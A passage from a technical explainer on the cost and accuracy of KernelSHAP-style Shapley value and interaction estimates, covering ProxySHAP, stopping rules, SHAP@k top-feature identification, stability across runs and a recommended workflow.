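Leaving most products out of the polynomial does not change what the Shapley value estimates converge to, but it leaves the omitted pairs without interaction estimates. Even with complementary pairs of coalitions, estimating all pairwise interactions requires at least d·(d − 1) coalitions, as in second-order PolySHAP, which is 380 for 20 features and 9,900 for 100.

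With 100 background rows, the latter requires 990,000 model evaluations just to determine the coefficients, and an accurate estimate requires more. For triples among 100 features, the cross-product matrix alone would take up about 220 gigabytes. Regressions on all groups are therefore realistic for pairs among a few dozen features and for triples among perhaps twenty.

### Using sparsity

Larger problems become manageable if most interactions are close to zero. *PolySHAP* extends the Faith-Shap regression to any list of products, but the list must first be chosen. Recent methods use a fitted model to choose it. One is ProxySPEX (2025), the tree-based method that Fumagalli and colleagues use to select products in OddSHAP.

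*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) proposes ProxySHAP, which estimates the interactions themselves. It extends regression-adjusted sampling to interactions by fitting a proxy for the game and optionally using the residuals to correct the estimates. The proxy can be a linear regression that includes products of features. Each product's coefficient then contributes to the interaction of every group of features in that product, so a coefficient of 12 for z2·z3·z4 adds 6 to the Shapley interaction of {2,3}.

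The other version uses boosted trees. Two features can interact in a tree only if they lie on the same path from root to leaf, so most interactions are exactly zero and the program does not have to list them. This version handled more than 1,000 features. ProxySPEX also starts from trees, but the computation needed to extract its Fourier terms can grow as 4 to the power of the tree depth.

The residual correction makes ProxySHAP consistent but increases its variance. For independent draws and a fixed stand-in, Thies and colleagues prove a variance bound proportional to d^(k−1)/m times the square of the largest residual, for groups of size k ≥ 2. With d = 100 features and m = 10,000 coalitions, d^(k−1)/m is 0.01 for pairs but 1 for triples, so the correction can add more error from variance than it removes from bias. They recommend the correction for fewer than 30 features, or when m is far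 larger than d^(k−1). The bound is only a guide in practice, because ProxySHAP uses the same coalitions for the fit and the correction.

Thies and colleagues compared the methods on 54 datasets, explaining 30 inputs from most of them. They report that ProxySHAP had lower errors than KernelSHAP-IQ and ProxySPEX at small and large budgets, often by orders of magnitude. The linear stand-in was competitive with the trees and sometimes beat them, which suggests that regression still works well when there are few enough products to fit. Many of the tabular models were themselves boosted trees, which favours a tree-based stand-in, but ProxySHAP kept its advantage on neural networks for text, images and graphs.

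One test replaced a regression with ProxySHAP to explain CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. The features were 60 to 72 image patches and words, which form about 1,800 to 2,600 pairs. Both methods estimated Faith-Banzhaf interactions, using 1,000 to 100,000 model calls. Without the correction, ProxySHAP gave better explanations than the original regression in about the same time. The correction took ten times as long and did not improve the explanations. Because CLIP's true interactions are unknown, the main score measured how quickly the match changed as patches and words were added or removed in the order the explanation suggested. This tests how useful an explanation is, but a good score does not prove that the individual interaction values are accurate.

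## How many model evaluations accurate estimates need

The number of model evaluations in a KernelSHAP explanation is the number of coalitions times the number of background rows. For a model with 50 features, the SHAP library uses 2·50 + 2,048 = 2,148 coalitions by default. With 100 background rows, explaining one prediction takes 214,800 model evaluations, and explaining a thousand takes about 215 million.

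Hwang and colleagues report that explaining 9,000 predictions on the Give Me Some Credit data, with 1,024 coalitions and 100 background rows for each, took about 24 hours on one NVIDIA L40S graphics processor. That is roughly 10,700 model evaluations per second, or ten seconds per prediction. At this speed, the 50-feature explanation would take 20 seconds.

Suppose sampling m coalitions contributes variance c/m and sampling K background rows contributes variance a/K, where a and c depend on the model and the input. For a fixed number of evaluations m·K, the total variance is smallest when the two contributions are equal, so adding coalitions reduces it little if the background variance is already the larger one. Halving both standard errors takes four times as many coalitions and four times as many rows, or 16 times as many evaluations.

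The factor is so large because KernelSHAP evaluates every coalition on every background row. For games whose coalition values are averages over random draws, Covert and Lee describe a design that needs less computation. It pairs each sampled coalition with a single draw, and the regression then averages over the draws. They used it for SAGE and Shapley Effects, where estimators that average first converged too slowly. The same design would suit background rows. Each coalition value would be noisier, but halving the error would take only four times as many evaluations.

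### Four meanings of "accurate"

An estimate can be accurate in the sense of a small total squared error, a small error for every feature, the correct order of the features, or the correct set of top features. Two made-up estimates for a five-feature model show how far these can diverge:

| | True values | Estimate A | Estimate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Feature 2 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
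| Feature 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Feature 4 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Feature 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Squared error, relative to the squared length of the true vector | | 0.4% | 7.9% |
| Largest error | | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Order correct | | no | yes |
| Top three correct | | no | yes |

Estimate A has a very small squared error but swaps features 2 and 4, so one of its top three features is wrong. Estimate B ranks every feature correctly, although its squared error is 19 times as large. Squared error also doesn't show how the error is distributed across features. With 100 features, a total squared error of 0.0001 can mean that every attribution is off by 0.001 or that only one is off, by 0.01.

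Most comparisons of estimators measure squared error. But someone who uses an explanation to rank features needs the order or the set of top features to be right, and that depends as much on the gaps between the Shapley values as on the size of the errors.

### A stopping rule and a forecast

Covert and Lee suggest sampling until every attribution's standard deviation is below a fraction t of the gap between the largest and smallest estimates. They use t = 0.01 in their example explanations.

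Because the variance falls in proportion to 1/L, where L is the number of draws, the standard deviation is σ/√L for some constant σ. One can therefore forecast the number of draws from a partial run:

N = [ σ / (t · range) ]²

where σ belongs to the feature with the largest standard deviation. If σ is 2, the range is 5 and t is 0.01, then N = (2/0.05)² = 1,600. After 1,600 draws the standard deviation is 2/40 = 0.05, which is 1 percent of 5. With 100 background rows, this takes 160,000 model evaluations. Halving t to 0.005 raises N to 6,400.

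For KernelSHAP, σ can be estimated from how much the estimates vary between small batches. If the estimates from batches of 100 draws have a standard deviation of 0.2, then σ is 0.2·√100 = 2. With paired sampling, each pair counts as one draw but uses two coalitions.

Covert and Lee compared forecasts of the required number of samples with the number actually needed for three explanations, one each of SHAP values on census data, Shapley Effects on bank data and SAGE on breast cancer data. They repeated each test many times (250 runs according to the text, 100 according to the figure's caption). Early forecasts were too high on average, but this bias shrank and the forecasts varied less as samples accumulated. Covert and Lee show this in a plot and do not give an average error. An early overestimate is still useful for planning because users can update it during the run.

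Estimates that meet the rule can still rank features in the wrong order. In the example, suppose the true values of two features differ by 0.05, which is 1 percent of the range. If their estimates are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.05, they come out in the wrong order about 24 percent of the time. Reducing this to 2.5 percent takes about 12,300 draws instead of 1,600. For a gap g, the number of draws needed is 2·(1.96·σ/g)², so halving the gap quadruples it. If two features have equal values, such as features 3 and 4 in the four-feature game with Shapley values 7, 9, 4 and 4, no sample size can determine an order.

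The forecast can also exceed the number of evaluations an exact calculation needs. In the four-feature game, the range is 5 and the largest σ with paired sampling is about 3.2 per pair. For t = 0.01, the formula gives about 4,200 pairs, or 8,300 coalitions drawn with replacement. The game has only 16 coalitions, and evaluating each once gives the exact Shapley values.

### Finding the top features

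Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP@k*, studied how to find the k features with the highest Shapley values without estimating all the values precisely. They had lending decisions in mind, since lenders in the United States must give rejected applicants reasons, usually the few features that counted most against the application.

A simple approach is to sample until the confidence interval of every feature is narrower than a tolerance ε. This wastes samples on features that clearly belong in the top group or clearly do not. Kariyappa and colleagues instead borrow a rule from the theory of multi-armed bandits, which deals with finding the best of several uncertain options:

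1. Split the features into the k with the highest current estimates and the rest.
2. In the top group, find the interval with the lowest lower end. In the other group, find the interval with the highest upper end.
3. Stop when the second of these ends exceeds the first by at most ε. Otherwise, keep sampling.

Every feature in the resulting set has a true Shapley value at most ε below the k-th highest, except with a chosen failure probability. The rule works with KernelSHAP and with a method that samples marginal contributions separately for each feature. The second method can also direct new samples to the two features that prevent a decision. KernelSHAP cannot do this because it estimates the values of all features together.

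Kariyappa and colleagues tested both on neural networks trained on four credit datasets. They looked for the top four features behind 56 to 100 rejections per dataset, with ε = 0.005 and a failure probability of one in a million. They used a single accepted applicant as the baseline, so each coalition took one model evaluation. The averages per explanation were:

| Dataset | d | All coalitions | KernelSHAP, all intervals narrow | KernelSHAP, new rule | Separate sampling, all intervals narrow | Separate sampling, new rule |
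|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 11 | 2,048 | 6,883 | 5,593 | 10,501 | 3,184 |
| UCI Credit Approval | 15 | 32,768 | 34,336 | 7,275 | 53,460 | 14,485 |
| HELOC | 23 | 8.4 million | 59,230 | 12,986 | 95,641 | 9,221 |
| German Credit | 61 | 2.3 × 10^18 | 221,114 | 27,632 | 397,607 | 27,982 |

The new rule reduced the number of model evaluations KernelSHAP needed by a factor of 1.2 to 8. Even so, the German Credit explanations took 13 times as many evaluations as the SHAP library's default for 61 features. On Give Me Some Credit, every method needed more than the 2,048 evaluations that would have given exact values.

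The required number of model evaluations is high partly because the allowed failure probability is so small. By the 1/L rule, accepting a 5 percent chance of failure would reduce the number to about a third. The stated probability is also less certain than it looks, because it relies on the normal distribution far out in its tails. The calculation assumes a single check of the stopping rule, but repeated checks give the procedure more chances to stop too early by chance.

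*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) proposes tests with the same aim and claims higher power and more reasonable assumptions than SHAP@k. One type uses finished estimates to verify the highest observed ranks, or the top set, at a chosen error rate. Another keeps sampling until the top set is established. For KernelSHAP, this second type uses a sequential probability ratio test, which is designed for data that arrive step by step. These guarantees also depend on approximately normal estimates or large samples.

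SHAP@k does not rank the features within the top group. Kariyappa and colleagues suggest running it for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on to get the order, but they did not test this.

### How much repeated runs differ

Hwang and colleagues repeated their runs with an ordinary number of model evaluations and a new background of 100 rows each time. For the FT-Transformer neural network, the three most important features changed between two runs in 24 percent of comparisons on census income data, 28 percent on German credit data, 30 percent on diabetes data and 49 percent on Give Me Some Credit.

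In the same comparisons, the distance between the attribution vectors suggested near-perfect stability. Hwang and colleagues used the typical distance between randomly generated explanations as a threshold, and the share of pairs above it rounded to zero for every dataset and model. But the threshold is lenient. Their formula gives about 0.125 for ten features, while explanations with 100 random rows on Give Me Some Credit were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from the full-data result. A stricter threshold might have flagged some of these differences. The changes in the top three do not depend on the threshold, and they are what a reader of a ranked list would notice.

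The study also retrained each model with different random seeds and explained the same predictions again. On the two small datasets, German credit and diabetes, retraining generally changed the explanations more than repeating the explanation of the same model did, though not for every model. On the two large datasets, repeating the explanation changed the results more than retraining did. More evaluations make the explanation of one trained model more precise, but they cannot remove the differences between equally good models. Those differences matter if the goal is to learn which features drive the outcome, but much less if it is to explain a decision that a particular model has already made.

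### What raises the number

**Many features.** For a given relative fit, the number of coalitions in Musco and Witter's theorem grows almost in proportion to d. The SHAP library's default budget barely grows at all:

| Features | Default coalitions | Coalitions per feature |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,088 | 104 |
| 50 | 2,148 | 43 |
| 100 | 2,248 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 4,048 | 4 |

Witter and colleagues report that the tree-based ProxySPEX is more accurate than KernelSHAP when the budget is at most about five coalitions per feature. KernelSHAP is more accurate at moderate and large budgets.

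With paired sampling, KernelSHAP is exact for two-way interactions, so its error comes from interactions among three or more features. In the four-feature game, all of the error comes from the term 12·z2·z3·z4. Changing the 12 to 24 would double every error and quadruple the number of pairs needed for a given precision.

**Close Shapley values** matter only when features are being ranked. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations of confident predictions (those with a probability above 90 or below 10 percent) were less stable for several models than explanations of predictions near 50 percent. Hwang and colleagues suggest that this is because the attributions for confident predictions are small, which leaves small gaps between them.

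Some models return a different output each time they run. Independent noise with standard deviation τ in each coalition value adds about 2H·τ²/L to the variance of each attribution, where L is the number of draws, d is the number of features and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1). With 50 features, τ = 0.1 and 2,148 draws, the noise in each attribution has a standard deviation of about 0.006. Reducing it to 0.001 takes about 88,000 draws.

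### Why no method can guarantee a small relative error

Sampling can estimate a Shapley value to within any chosen absolute error, and the number of samples that suffices can be calculated in advance. If the model's output lies between 0 and 1, averaging about 74,000 random marginal contributions estimates one Shapley value to within 0.01 with 95 percent probability, regardless of the number of features or how they interact. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities. Most games need far fewer samples.

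A relative guarantee, for example that every estimate is between half and twice the true value, is much harder to give. The satisfiability problem, which is known to be hard, can be turned into this task. It asks whether any assignment of true or false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. For a formula with d − 1 variables, let each variable be a feature that counts as true when present, and add one more feature as a switch. Define v(S) as 1 if S contains the switch and its other features make the formula true, and as 0 otherwise.

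The switch adds 1 to every coalition that satisfies the formula and 0 to every other coalition. Its Shapley value is therefore positive if the formula has a solution and zero otherwise. The same is true of any estimate within a factor of two, so such an estimate is enough to determine whether the formula has a solution. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also solve a huge class of problems with no known fast method. Guaranteeing relative accuracy for arbitrary games is therefore NP-hard, even when each coalition value is easy to compute.

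Absolute and relative error can differ greatly. If a formula with 49 variables has exactly one solution, in which 24 variables are true, the Shapley value of the switch is about 3 × 10^−16. KernelSHAP with 2,148 coalitions would almost certainly return zero, which has a negligible absolute error but a relative error of 100 percent.

Trained models are rarely this pathological, and the result does not rule out good relative accuracy for ordinary ones, but that accuracy has to be checked for each model. Ratios between small attributions can be especially unreliable, because a standard error of 0.01 hardly matters for a value of 0.4 but makes a value of 0.01 indistinguishable from zero.

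### A working procedure

1. If 2^d coalitions times K rows is affordable, evaluate all of them.
2. Otherwise, sample coalitions in complementary pairs, with the L1 penalty switched off, and use a small pilot run to forecast the number of draws.
3. Run the explanation at least five times with the same background rows, and report the average with a confidence interval for each feature.
4. Run it again with new background rows each time, to see how much they add to the variation.
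5. Report the numbers of coalitions and background rows, the way missing features were filled in, and how often each feature was among the top few.

At the speed Hwang and colleagues reached, enumerating all coalitions with 100 background rows takes about five minutes per prediction for 15 features and nearly three hours for 20. According to SHAP's *Exact explainer* page, the library's separate tool for enumeration can order the coalitions so that few features change from one to the next, which may reduce the number of model calls.

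Five runs are the bare minimum for step 3. The standard deviation from five runs is uncertain by about 35 percent, compared with 24 percent for ten. A 95 percent interval for the average of five runs extends 1.24 run-to-run standard deviations to each side, because the multiplier for so few runs is 2.78 instead of 1.96. That average is about as precise as one run with five times as many random draws. Hwang and colleagues found that the seed setting in the library's KernelSHAP does not control which coalitions it samples, so anyone who needs to reproduce an explanation should save its attributions.

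Comparing steps 3 and 4 shows whether to add background rows or coalitions. Suppose a feature's attribution has a standard deviation of 0.03 with fixed background rows and 0.05 with new ones. Variances of independent errors add, so the background contributes a standard deviation of √(0.05² − 0.03²) = 0.04. This is larger than the 0.03 from sampling coalitions, so adding rows would help more than adding coalitions.

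### When another method is better

Methods that use the model's structure can compute exact Shapley values for tree ensembles and linear models without sampling coalitions. Olsen and Jullum note that fast methods also exist for conditional Shapley values of linear and tree-based models, but that those for neural networks cover only marginal Shapley values.

For other models, the main alternative is permutation sampling. With 50 features and 100 background rows, sampling one feature order and its reverse takes about 10,000 model evaluations. This gives exact Shapley values if the model has no interactions among three or more features. KernelSHAP uses about 21 times as many evaluations by default.

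Olsen and Jullum prefer KernelSHAP because it uses every coalition value to estimate every feature's Shapley value. This helps most when coalition values are slow to compute, as with conditional expectations or large models. The evidence broadly supports their preference. Witter and colleagues report that the error of their own method can be 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 11 times lower than permutation sampling's, which makes KernelSHAP the more accurate of those two.

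When the model is very fast, solving the regressions can take longer than running the model. In the German Credit test by Kariyappa and colleagues, the two versions with the new rule needed almost the same number of evaluations, but KernelSHAP took 2.28 seconds and separate sampling took 0.15 seconds. Permutation methods can also be more convenient. The R function *permshap* calculates exact values for models with up to eight features. For models with more features, it continues until the values are sufficiently precise and returns standard errors.

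The SHAP library no longer selects KernelSHAP by default, so users have to call shap.KernelExplainer directly to get it. The main interface, shap.Explainer, defaults to "auto", which chooses an algorithm to suit the model and the way of hiding features. The documentation lists seven algorithms: permutation, partition, tree, linear, deep, exact and additive. For a generic model, whose structure the library cannot use, this leaves exact enumeration, permutation sampling and the partition method. The partition method groups the features into a hierarchy and returns Owen values, which generally differ from Shapley values. A study that reports "SHAP values" should therefore name the algorithm that produced them.
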